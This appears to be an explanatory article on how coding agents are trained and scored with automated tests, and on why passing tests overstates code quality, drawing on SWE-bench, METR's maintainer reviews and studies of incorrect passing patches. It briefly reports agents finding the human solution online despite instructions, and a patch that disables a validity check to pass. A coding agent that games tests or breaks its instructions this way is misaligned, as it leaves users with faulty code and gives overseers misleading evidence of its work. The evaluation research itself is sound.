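# The gap between passing tests and lasting software quality in coding agents

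## How coding agents are trained and scored on tests

A coding agent is a large language model that can work on a real codebase. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, lets it search and read files, run terminal commands, edit code and submit the result. The agent starts from a written request, such as a bug report, and takes dozens or hundreds of steps on its own to produce a change.

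Developers of coding agents have to judge many thousands of attempts and can't pay someone to read every one, so they rely mostly on automated tests, which software engineers already used. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result against what the test's author expected. When the agent stops, a computer runs the tests, and the outcome becomes the agent's score. Benchmarks report the share of tasks on which the tests passed. In training, the same score determines how the model changes.

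An agent's test score arrives minutes after its last edit, but much of what makes code good or bad comes out later, when another developer reads the change, somebody has to modify it, or customers use it. Whether the early score predicts these later results matters beyond software, because anyone who trains on quick feedback is assuming that it tracks what happens afterwards. In most fields that assumption is hard to check, since the consequences take years and have many causes. It is easier to check in software, where the early signal is precise and a project's history records every change, who accepted it and what somebody later had to repair. If quick feedback turns out to be a poor guide in software, that is a bad sign for fields where feedback is vaguer. A good result in software would be weaker evidence about those fields.

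### One episode

An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the submitted code. The usual template comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. A maintainer, someone with the authority to accept changes into the project, reviews each pull request and then merges it (makes it part of the project), asks for revisions or turns it down. The SWE-bench team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files, and they dropped any whose tests did not run properly. That left 2,294 tasks. Each task gives the agent the issue and the project as it was before the human's change, and holds back the human's tests for grading. Researchers call the human-written change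 the golden patch.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that human developers had screened for fairness, includes an example task from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS`, which turns a typed formula into an algebraic expression, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report gives the few lines of code that trigger the crash and the error message, which shows that the function tries to read a variable before assigning it a value.

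The agent gets the issue text and the whole repository. In the original benchmark, the issue averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the code to change. The agent sees neither the golden patch nor the tests that came with it (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). In an ordinary run on the sympy issue, the agent might search for kernS, open the file, run the user's example to see it crash, change a few lines, and run the example again. It may also write its own tests. It then calls a submit command, and the difference between the old and new files is its patch.

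Now the grading. *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training methods, spells out a typical procedure. The grading program opens a fresh container (an isolated, disposable copy of the computing environment), resets the repository to its starting point and applies the agent's patch. Next it restores the protected test files, so that an agent gains nothing by editing them, and runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the golden patch is in. They check the requested change. For the sympy issue, the line that the developers added was `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`, which is the user's crashing example with the right answer attached.
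- Pass-to-pass tests succeed before the change and have to go on succeeding. They check that the agent has not broken something else. SWE-bench runs a median of 51 additional tests per task for this purpose. Brand and Denain point out that in SWE-bench Verified they come only from the test files that the human's pull request touched, so they are a slice of the project's full test suite.

Write F for the first set, P for the second and c for the codebase with the agent's patch applied. The episode-end reward is then

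R(c) = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes on c; otherwise R(c) = 0.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that under this rule, a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count as the same failure. All passing patches also score the same. A patch that returned the right answer for (2\*x)/(x-1) but still crashed on similar formulas would satisfy the sympy assertion, and would score 1 unless one of the pass-to-pass tests caught it.

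Hidden tests also assume certain names and formats. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research institute documents its own runs, explains why its prompt warns agents not to modify the tests. Without the warning, an agent might reorganise the code sensibly but rename a method, and fail because the hidden tests still call the old name.

### From a score to a habit

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. These choices can go differently each time, so eight attempts at the same task give eight different episodes. Reinforcement learning scores the attempts and makes the model's choices in the better ones more probable.

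*DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project of Together AI and Agentica, is a convenient example because the team published its code, data and training logs. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 4,500 tasks. The agent had a terminal, a search function, a file editor and a submit command. Each training step ran eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, or 512 episodes in all. The reward was 1 if the patch passed every test in a selected sample of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

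If two of the eight attempts at a task pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. In the simplest version of the method, the training algorithm uses only these differences to adjust the model's parameters slightly, making every token in the two passing attempts more probable in similar contexts and every token in the six failing ones less probable. (Together AI's version compares each attempt with the other seven, which changes the numbers slightly.) After 200 such steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. Tests are a strong training signal, and the later evidence does not contradict this.

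A task gives no signal when all eight attempts get the same reward, because then no attempt is above average. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often that happens. If a single attempt passes with probability q, all eight agree with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% at q = 0.1 and 66% at q = 0.05, so the hardest tasks usually give no signal. Their remedy is partial credit. The reward is the fraction of requested checks that pass, or zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requests scores 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks an existing test scores zero. This is a finer signal than plain pass or fail, though it still consists entirely of checks written before the episode began.

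Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI call reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards "a standard stage in training coding agents". Published reports support this for open and semi-open models. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes using a binary pass/fail result directly as the reward, in episodes of up to 200 turns, and then applying the method to the flagship Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on real GitHub issues with rewards from unit tests, and a run that covered roughly 120,000 environments. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses test execution instead of an earlier kind of reward, textual similarity to the human's patch, partly because test execution left fewer shortcuts.

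Much less is public about how closed commercial models are trained. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released an unusually detailed account in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its reward depends on correctness, succinctness and "conformance to software engineering principles", with separate rewards for coding style and communication. At least one commercial developer therefore trains on more than tests. But Cursor doesn't give the weights or explain how it scores correctness in training, so readers can't tell how much style matters. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, also notes that concrete training details for some coding systems are "limited publicly". It is reasonable to infer from the practices of open competitors that closed laboratories rely heavily on tests, but outsiders can't measure how heavily.

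### What the reward leaves alone

The two passing attempts out of eight might differ in quality. The first might correct four lines in the faulty function, while the second copies the function, repairs the copy, points one caller at it and leaves the broken original in place. Both would pass every test and get +0.75, so the update would make both approaches more probable without favouring the first over the second. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the many qualities that the tests do not measure. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), another survey, mentions code that meets its functional requirements but is insecure, hard to understand or inefficient.

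Rewarding agents for passing tests can also affect their other habits indirectly, for better or worse. Some good habits help an agent pass, so training strengthens them. Together AI found that its agent had learned to think through edge cases and to find and run the project's existing tests, although neither was rewarded directly. But training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones. The same team saw agents reach a correct patch within about ten steps and then edit random files. Rewarding the attempts that still passed reinforced the random editing, and performance eventually collapsed. The team fixed this by excluding any attempt that hit a time or length limit before the agent had deliberately submitted. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as a general difficulty that the success signal usually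 comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions, so it is hard to tell which actions led to success.

Once the grading program has read off the score, the container is no longer needed. The standard format also has no second task that starts from the code the first one left behind, so a patch that would double the next developer's work does not lower the model's score.

### Two error rates

The gap between tests and any later standard has two parts. A false acceptance is a patch that passes the tests and fails the later standard. A false rejection is a patch that fails the tests and would have met it. Here is an invented example with 100 patches, where the later standard is whether a maintainer would merge the patch as it stands:

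| | Maintainer would merge | Maintainer would not merge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 30 | 20 (false acceptances) | 50 |
| Tests fail | 5 (false rejections) | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The benchmark score is 50%, and the share of patches worth merging is 35%. Of the 50 patches that passed, 20 should not have, a false acceptance rate of 40%. Of the 50 that failed, 5 were fine, a false rejection rate of 10%. Some researchers instead divide by the column totals, which are the numbers of bad and good patches. By that method, 20 of the 65 bad patches passed (31%) and 5 of the 35 good ones failed (14%). Both methods are legitimate, but their figures are not interchangeable, so it matters which one a study reports. It also matters which patches were reviewed, because reviewers who read only passing patches can estimate what share of those are bad but learn nothing about the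 patches that failed.

In practice, tests sometimes pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) documents what it calls plausible but incorrect patches, which pass the benchmark's tests. OpenAI describes a scikit-learn task whose hidden test requires the exact wording of a warning message that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix can fail. Flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, add noise in both directions.

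False acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in a headline score. An agent with 20 of each among 100 patches would get the correct score, even though 40 patches were marked wrongly. The errors don't cancel out in training, because false acceptances teach the model to repeat work it should avoid and false rejections steer it away from good work. The error rates of a test suite also depend on whose patches it tests. After long training to pass tests, a model may well produce a different mix of passing patches than it did before, so a rate measured in 2024 may not apply to an agent from 2026.

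### Four points of judgement

The table's columns depend on which standard is chosen, and several are possible because a piece of code is judged more than once.

Tests at the end of the episode are the first check on an agent's code. They take minutes (Together AI allowed five, the official SWE-bench evaluation thirty) and examine how the code behaves on inputs written in advance.

A maintainer then reviews the patch, typically hours to weeks later, before deciding whether to merge it. The maintainer asks whether the patch solves the right problem, follows the project's conventions, or duplicates something that already exists, and whether the project wants to maintain it. Researchers call a patch mergeable if a maintainer would accept it without further changes. Review covers far more than tests do, but it is partly guesswork because the reviewer has to predict future problems.

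Maintainability is how easily someone can correctly change the code later, and technical debt is the extra work that today's change adds to later ones. An agent that copies a function creates debt because the next developer to alter that behaviour has to find both versions and may find only one. Tests run on the day of the patch can't detect this, because the code does what it should. To measure it, someone has to attempt the next change and see how it goes.

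Use in production comes last, with real users and inputs that no test author thought of. The problems that appear there include outages, security holes and quiet reversals of earlier changes. People ultimately care about these results, but they are the hardest to trace to a particular change, since a company may ship hundreds of changes in the week that something breaks.

The studies below follow this scale roughly in order of delay, starting with human review of patches that had already passed their tests. The order is not strict, because much code reaches users long before anyone edits it again, and some never needs a second edit. The kind of evidence also changes. Researchers can rerun a test or a review under controlled conditions, but to study production they mostly have to use company records and compare teams that differ in many other ways.

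## METR's two comparisons of test results with human review

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It has twice taken patches written by coding agents, checked which passed the hidden tests, and had people review them as they would a real pull request. For a study in August 2025, METR's own staff reviewed 15 patches by one model. For a study in March 2026, working maintainers reviewed nearly 300 patches by five models. Both times, the reviewers rejected a large share of the patches that had passed the tests.

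### Eighteen issues and one model

Earlier in 2025, a METR trial found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. This was surprising because the leading models could already resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 considered whether these test scores were part of the explanation.

METR took 18 issues from that trial, choosing ones whose human solutions included tests and starting with the shortest tasks. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a very large library of JavaScript functions, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The original developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic harness, attempted each issue without seeing the tests from the human solution.

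The agent had internet access and both projects are public, so in several runs it found the human's solution on GitHub, although its instructions forbade looking at later code. METR excluded those runs. Of the rest, 38% passed the human authors' tests, with a margin of error of 19 points.

METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of the 18, skipping three for lack of time. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem and counted a patch as mergeable only if it had none of them. No patch was mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

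| Problem | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% (1 run) | 100% (11 runs) |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% (4) | 91% (10) |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% (3) | 89% (8 of 9) |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 75% (3) | 73% (8) |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% (2) | 64% (7) |

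(Two of the failing runs were on tasks that needed no documentation.)

One of the four patches that passed the tests still got the core functionality wrong. On the other four rows, the passing runs did about as badly as the failing ones, as you'd expect if passing the tests were unrelated to documentation, formatting or readability. But with four runs in a column, each run moves a percentage by 25 points, so a fairly strong link could exist without showing up here.

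Zero out of four is also weak evidence about how many passing patches are mergeable. If the true share were 40%, four patches picked at random would all be unmergeable about one time in eight. METR's first chart of the result gave the 0% an error bar of zero width, which METR later acknowledged was a mistake.

The agent's instructions explain some of the failures but not all. The prompt never mentioned documentation, which may be partly why so many patches lacked it. It did tell the agent to run the project's linting steps (automatic checks of style and formatting), but 11 of the 15 patches still had problems of that kind.

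METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each patch mergeable. The average was 42 minutes over all 15 patches and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, with a minimum of 15. By subtraction, the failing patches needed about 48 minutes each, so passing the tests did go with less remaining work. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, and METR puts the remaining work on a passing patch at about a third of that, so on a generous reading the agent had done two-thirds of the job. The saving is smaller if the estimate leaves out the time needed to read the patch and find its faults. METR's staff made these estimates without the original developers, by comparing the patches with the human solutions, and METR calls them very rough.

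### A function that passed 26 tests

One of the four passing patches shows what the reviewers objected to. To resolve a stdlib-js issue, the patch had to add `sliceGraphemeClusters(str, start, end)`, which cuts a piece out of a text by counting grapheme clusters, the technical name for characters as a reader sees them. JavaScript's built-in `slice` counts storage units instead. A tulip emoji and a pizza emoji take up two units each, and a pointing hand with a skin tone takes up four. In a text made of those three emojis, using `slice` to get the second character returns one of the tulip's two units, which shows up as a broken symbol. The new function should return the pizza.

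The human's solution, in condensed form, works like this:

```
count the clusters with numGraphemeClusters   (already in the project)
adjust start and end if they are negative or too large
walk through the text one cluster at a time:
    keep the cluster if its position lies between start and end
    stop on reaching end
```

And the agent's:

```
raise an error unless str is a string and start and end are integers
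list the cluster boundaries with findAllBreaks   (a new helper)
count = number of boundaries + 1
return an empty text if count is 0
adjust start and end if they are negative or too large
cut the text at the boundaries for start and end
```

For the three emojis, the agent's helper produces the boundaries 2 and 4, which separate the three characters. The second character runs from 2 to 4, so the function returns the pizza, as the human's does. The agent's function passed all 26 test cases the human developers had written, which covered skin tones, family emojis, Hindi and Chinese text, negative positions and positions past the end. METR judged the two versions functionally identical.

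METR still recorded four of the five problems. The patch lacked adequate tests and documentation, and it had formatting errors. The code was more verbose than the human's, checked types unnecessarily, and used its own helper to count clusters instead of the project's existing function. It also checked for a count of 0, which is impossible because the count is the number of boundaries plus one. METR estimated that fixing the patch would take 15 minutes, the lowest estimate in the sample.

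None of this affects a user who calls the function today. If a maintainer later fixes a mistake in the project's counting function, the agent's function won't get the fix. That is a small drawback for one function, and the rest is debatable, since the agent's version goes through the text only once, while the human's counts first and then goes through it. The missing documentation and tests are harder to defend, because people in a library with hundreds of contributors rely on both to use and change code they didn't write.

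Two other patches that METR published in the same detail show that test results can be a poor guide to how much work remains. On a hypothesis issue, the agent wrote a two-line fix that ignored settings a user might have registered, and it failed two of the five test functions. METR estimated that repairing it would take 20 minutes. On another stdlib-js issue, the agent's function for visiting every element of a list had no core functional fault. It returned the list, while the human's version returned nothing, but the issue didn't specify which was right and the tests didn't cover the return value. METR estimated 30 minutes of repair because the tests, documentation and formatting all needed work.

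METR listed several reasons not to generalise. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than much ordinary software. Issues that come with many good tests may be more clearly specified than most. The harness was basic, and METR had made only a modest effort to get the model to perform at its best. The most serious limitation was that the reviewers weren't maintainers of either project, so they had to guess what a maintainer would accept.

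### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR addressed that problem by recruiting four active maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge a PR. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing framework). METR found them by cold email, paid them by the hour, and added a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

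The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already done for its benchmarking page, with five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patches in their usual way, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. They also rated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

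METR made two exceptions to normal practice. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request, because it no longer worked on the old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. In most cases METR had already deleted leftover debugging files.

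These tasks were much smaller than the ones in the 2025 study. The average human patch changed about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in that study. METR therefore warns against comparing the two results directly.

The maintainers read 296 agent patches. The main result is based on the 265 that had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR assumed that a maintainer would also have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had the maintainers read 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. That suggests a low rate of false rejections on these three projects, but the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and weren't a random sample.

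### What the 68% baseline does

Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, so a rejection doesn't always mean the patch is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 golden patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%, meaning they would merge its patches half as often as code the projects had already accepted. Test scores need no adjustment, since every golden patch passes the tests.

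After the adjustment, maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply the averages behind them. If T is the average test score and M the average share that maintainers would merge, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M / 0.68 = 24.2,

which gives M ≈ 23 and T ≈ 58. So out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests, maintainers would have merged about 23, and about 35 were false acceptances in the sense of the last section. That's 60% of the passing patches.

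Out of 58 golden patches, which are human-written and already merged, the same maintainers would have merged about 39 and sent back about 18. Human-written code would therefore have received roughly half of the 35 rejections too. The other half, about 17 patches, is the agents' shortfall. Dividing 17 by 0.68 gives roughly the 24-point gap, which is larger than 17 because of this adjustment.

METR's headline finding is that roughly half of the patches that pass tests would not be merged, even after adjusting for noise. By the arithmetic above, the average rejection rate is a little over 40% with the adjustment and about 60% without it. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that half to two-thirds would be rejected, depending on the model, which is in line with the unadjusted rate. People quote all of these numbers as "the METR result", so it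 helps to check which one they mean.

Passing tests is a poor training signal for mergeability on small fixes to mature projects. A reward of 1 for passing would have gone to 58 attempts here, of which maintainers would have accepted 23 without changes. The reward does rule out a lot of bad work, since maintainers found almost nothing of value among the failing patches, but it doesn't separate good passing patches from middling ones.

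### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. From least to most serious, the reasons were poor code quality (bad style, verbose code or ignoring the project's standards), breaking other code, and core functionality failure, where the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs. Some rejections had no recorded reason.

The mix differed between models, and the test scores hid some of the differences:

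- Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both the tests and the maintainers. The maintainers also found core functionality failures in more of its passing patches.
- Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 reviewed patches against 51), but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its work. Patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.
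- Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only slightly more tests than Opus 4 (63 against 60). Its improvement was mostly in code quality.
- GPT-5 passed as many tests as Opus 4 (61 against 60), and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

The comparison of GPT-5 with Opus 4 is the most relevant to the wider question, because the two models had about the same test scores but maintainers judged them differently. The step from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 also shows a gap between test results and human review. Going from a wrong patch to a correct but badly written one is real progress, and test scores should reflect it. But the benchmark then counts the issue as solved while a maintainer still has work to do.

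Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that the code quality rejections were based on the maintainer's opinion of good style. He also pointed out that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and took that as a sign that patches that pass the tests do work in the project. His second point fits SWE-bench's design, which uses pass-to-pass tests to catch breakages.

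He is partly right about style, but two of METR's results limit his argument. The same opinionated reviewers also judged the golden patches, which did better. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of golden patches meet a standard of that kind, including most of the third that were rejected over quibbles under the strict rule. With the lenient standard, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. So about a third of the original gap comes from patches that the maintainers thought were nearly mergeable, and two-thirds from patches that they thought needed more work.

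### Weak points in the design

METR calculated its error bars as if the 68% baseline were exact, but it comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The average gap would be roughly 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, so a gap remains, but its size is less certain than the standard error of 2.7 suggests.

Nobody knows why some golden patches failed review. Dividing by 68% assumes that these rejections were all noise, and that maintainers reject good agent patches at the same rate as good human ones. But some rejections may not have been noise, because the issues are old and a project's standards may have tightened since. Maintainers might also have recognised some golden patches, which had been merged into projects they work on. If they did, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. They could also have guessed which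 patches came from a model, since METR concedes that AI-written code has habits an experienced reader may spot. A reviewer who distrusts such code could have marked it down, and dividing by 68% wouldn't correct for that.

The golden patches were finished work, typically merged after comments and revisions, whereas the agents submitted once, with no feedback. The fair comparison would be with humans' first drafts, whose acceptance rate is probably below the golden patches' 68%. METR says it is not comparing AI and humans under equal conditions. The rating also has only two values, so "request changes" can mean anything from renaming a variable to a complete rewrite. Requests for changes are an ordinary step toward a merge, and "would not be merged" here means "would not be merged as submitted".

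Without automatic tests and style checks, maintainers might have accepted patches that would have failed them or rejected patches that would have passed. The other two departures from normal practice helped the agents, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed debugging files. In the 2025 study, all four passing patches lacked adequate tests, so a project that requires adequate tests would probably have rejected more patches.

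There were only four reviewers. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. But Sphinx and pytest had a single maintainer each, so the pytest figure might reflect the project or one strict reviewer. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing several attempts at the same issue. Test scores on these 95 issues also closely match the scores on all 500, so the sample wasn't unusually hard for the agents.

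METR says its results do not show a limit on what the agents can do. It expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, a possibility that other researchers have since tested. It also says benchmarks are still informative and useful for comparing models. But it warns against concluding from a score of 60% that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. On this evidence that conclusion is wrong, at least for a single unsupervised attempt. It is still unknown what the agents could have achieved after one round of review comments, which is closer to how developers use them.

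### A gap of 24 points or a factor of seven

METR also expressed the result as a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For each model, it fitted one curve of success against task length using the test results and another using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
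|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon is about seven times longer when measured by tests than by maintainers' decisions. This ratio and the 24-point gap come from the same decisions. The ratio looks much worse because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so lowering the success rate a little at every length greatly shortens the task length at which it reaches 50%.

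The sevenfold figure is less reliable than the 24-point figure. SWE-bench Verified contains few very short or very long tasks, so several of these horizons are extrapolations. METR describes the right-hand column as a fit to the merge decisions and doesn't mention dividing by the golden baseline. If it didn't divide, part of the factor of seven comes from the reviewer noise that the adjusted score removes. METR claims only that tests overstate the horizon by a large amount.

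### Is the gap growing?

METR fitted a straight line through each set of scores by release date and found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. If the difference is real, test scores become more misleading with each new model, rather than overstating quality by a fixed amount that readers can correct for.

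The estimate also depends heavily on METR's choices. Dividing the maintainers' scores by the golden baseline of 0.68 makes their line steeper and brings it closer to the other, so without that adjustment the difference is 15.5 points a year. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. This removed only GPT-5, which came late in the period and did badly on code quality, so it pulls down the end of the maintainers' line. The maintainers' line rose more slowly for Sphinx and pytest and faster for scikit-learn, although the scikit-learn result is noisy. The gap in scores, unlike the difference in slopes, remained in every version of the analysis, and was 20.6 points with GPT-5 left out.

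The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* makes a stronger claim from the same chart. It ignores the test scores and argues that merge rates haven't risen since early 2025. It uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model, fits a trend to the others, measures how badly that trend predicts the missing model, and repeats this for each model. The average squared error, where lower is better, is 0.0129 for a gentle upward slope, 0.0117 for a single step up around the end of 2024, and 0.0100 for a flat line. The post concludes that language models have not improved at programming for over a year.

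These results don't support a conclusion that strong. Taking square roots, the typical prediction error is about 11 points for the slope, 11 for the step and 10 for the flat line, so the three are nearly tied. With only five models, this kind of test favours the simplest shape, because every extra feature of the line has to be estimated from four noisy data points. The step is especially hard to test this way because only one model came out before it, and removing that model leaves nothing from which to estimate the earlier level. The flat line also has the lowest error over the whole period, which would mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as good as its successors. But METR saw a large jump between that model and the next, so the flat line's lower error reflects the small sample more than the models' performance. The post does establish that these data can't show a rise in merge rates during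 2025, and METR's own wording on the trend is nearly as cautious.

Readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected that its chart doesn't follow any one product line, because the five models mix Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line with its larger Opus models and one from OpenAI. Several also said that the noticeable improvement came with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which METR didn't test. The blog's author had anticipated this in a postscript, writing that people had claimed similar leaps throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

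Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer review since. METR's *Notes* page, which lists its shorter publications, shows no repeat up to 16 November 2026. The measured gap therefore covers models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and several generations have followed.

Joel Becker, one of the researchers on the March study, expects the gap to matter less with time. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his view that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly. A factor of seven is just under three doublings, or 8 to 17 months at that pace. Counting from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent would reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard between mid-2026 and early 2027. But this assumes that agents get better at writing code maintainers accept as fast as they get better at passing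 tests, and METR's trend data couldn't establish whether they do. Test scores would also have risen by then, so the gap might be as wide as before.

The closest later work is a benchmark called FrontierCode, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and defined what "mergeable" means there, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each submission is scored against a weighted list of criteria and gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Anyone can reuse the maintainers' standards to score a new model without recruiting reviewers again. However, the maintainers have to predict which faults matter, whereas METR's four maintainers could object to whatever they found in the patch.

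## What benchmark tests wrongly accept and wrongly reject

METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches because the code was clumsy and others because it didn't work. Passing code that doesn't work is the more serious error, since tests are meant to check whether code works. Several teams have studied correctness separately from style and found that tests accept some incorrect patches and reject some correct ones.

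### Passing patches that turned out to be wrong

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examines 877 patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three strong agents of the time, which passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average.

The study first ran every existing test file in each project, not just the ones that the human's pull request had touched. It reran suspicious tests 20 times on the golden patch to weed out flaky ones, and ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions. That left 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something. One Django patch changed how the framework encodes session data in an older format, and apparently the existing decoder could no longer read the result. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

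They then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts a language model to compare the golden patch with the agent's patch and write a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Two correct programs can differ on details that nobody specified, so a difference doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. They inspected 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

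One of the wrong patches was for sympy, the algebra library. A user had reported that creating an ordinary point such as (1, 2) crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when sympy was in a mode that postpones calculation. In that mode, the check for imaginary numbers rejected every input. The developers fixed the check, while the agent disabled it in that mode. The agent's patch made the user's example work, but it also let sympy accept points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to refuse. The benchmark's tests missed this because none of them tested an imaginary coordinate in that mode.

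If the rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 holds for all 260 that PatchDiff flagged, about 74 of them are wrong. The full test suites caught another 23 that PatchDiff missed, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877 patches. Counting these as failures lowers the average score by a little over 6 points. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed the developers' full test suites, so running the full suites is not enough to catch every wrong patch.

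The 11% is a conservative figure because it counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the rate would be 31%. One of these patches was for an issue where matplotlib, a plotting library, couldn't save a figure to disk because the figure held a link to a window on the screen. The agent's patch dropped the link when saving and left it empty on reloading, while the developers' version could still find the window object after reloading. The issue didn't specify which behavior was correct.

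*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined patches from 45 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of December 2024. The study used GPT-4o to write extra tests, ran them on both the golden patch and the agents' patches, and had two people review every case where the results differed. It found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values in two columns of data, x and y. The benchmark's test had missing values in both columns, so it accepted an agent's patch that failed when only x had them.

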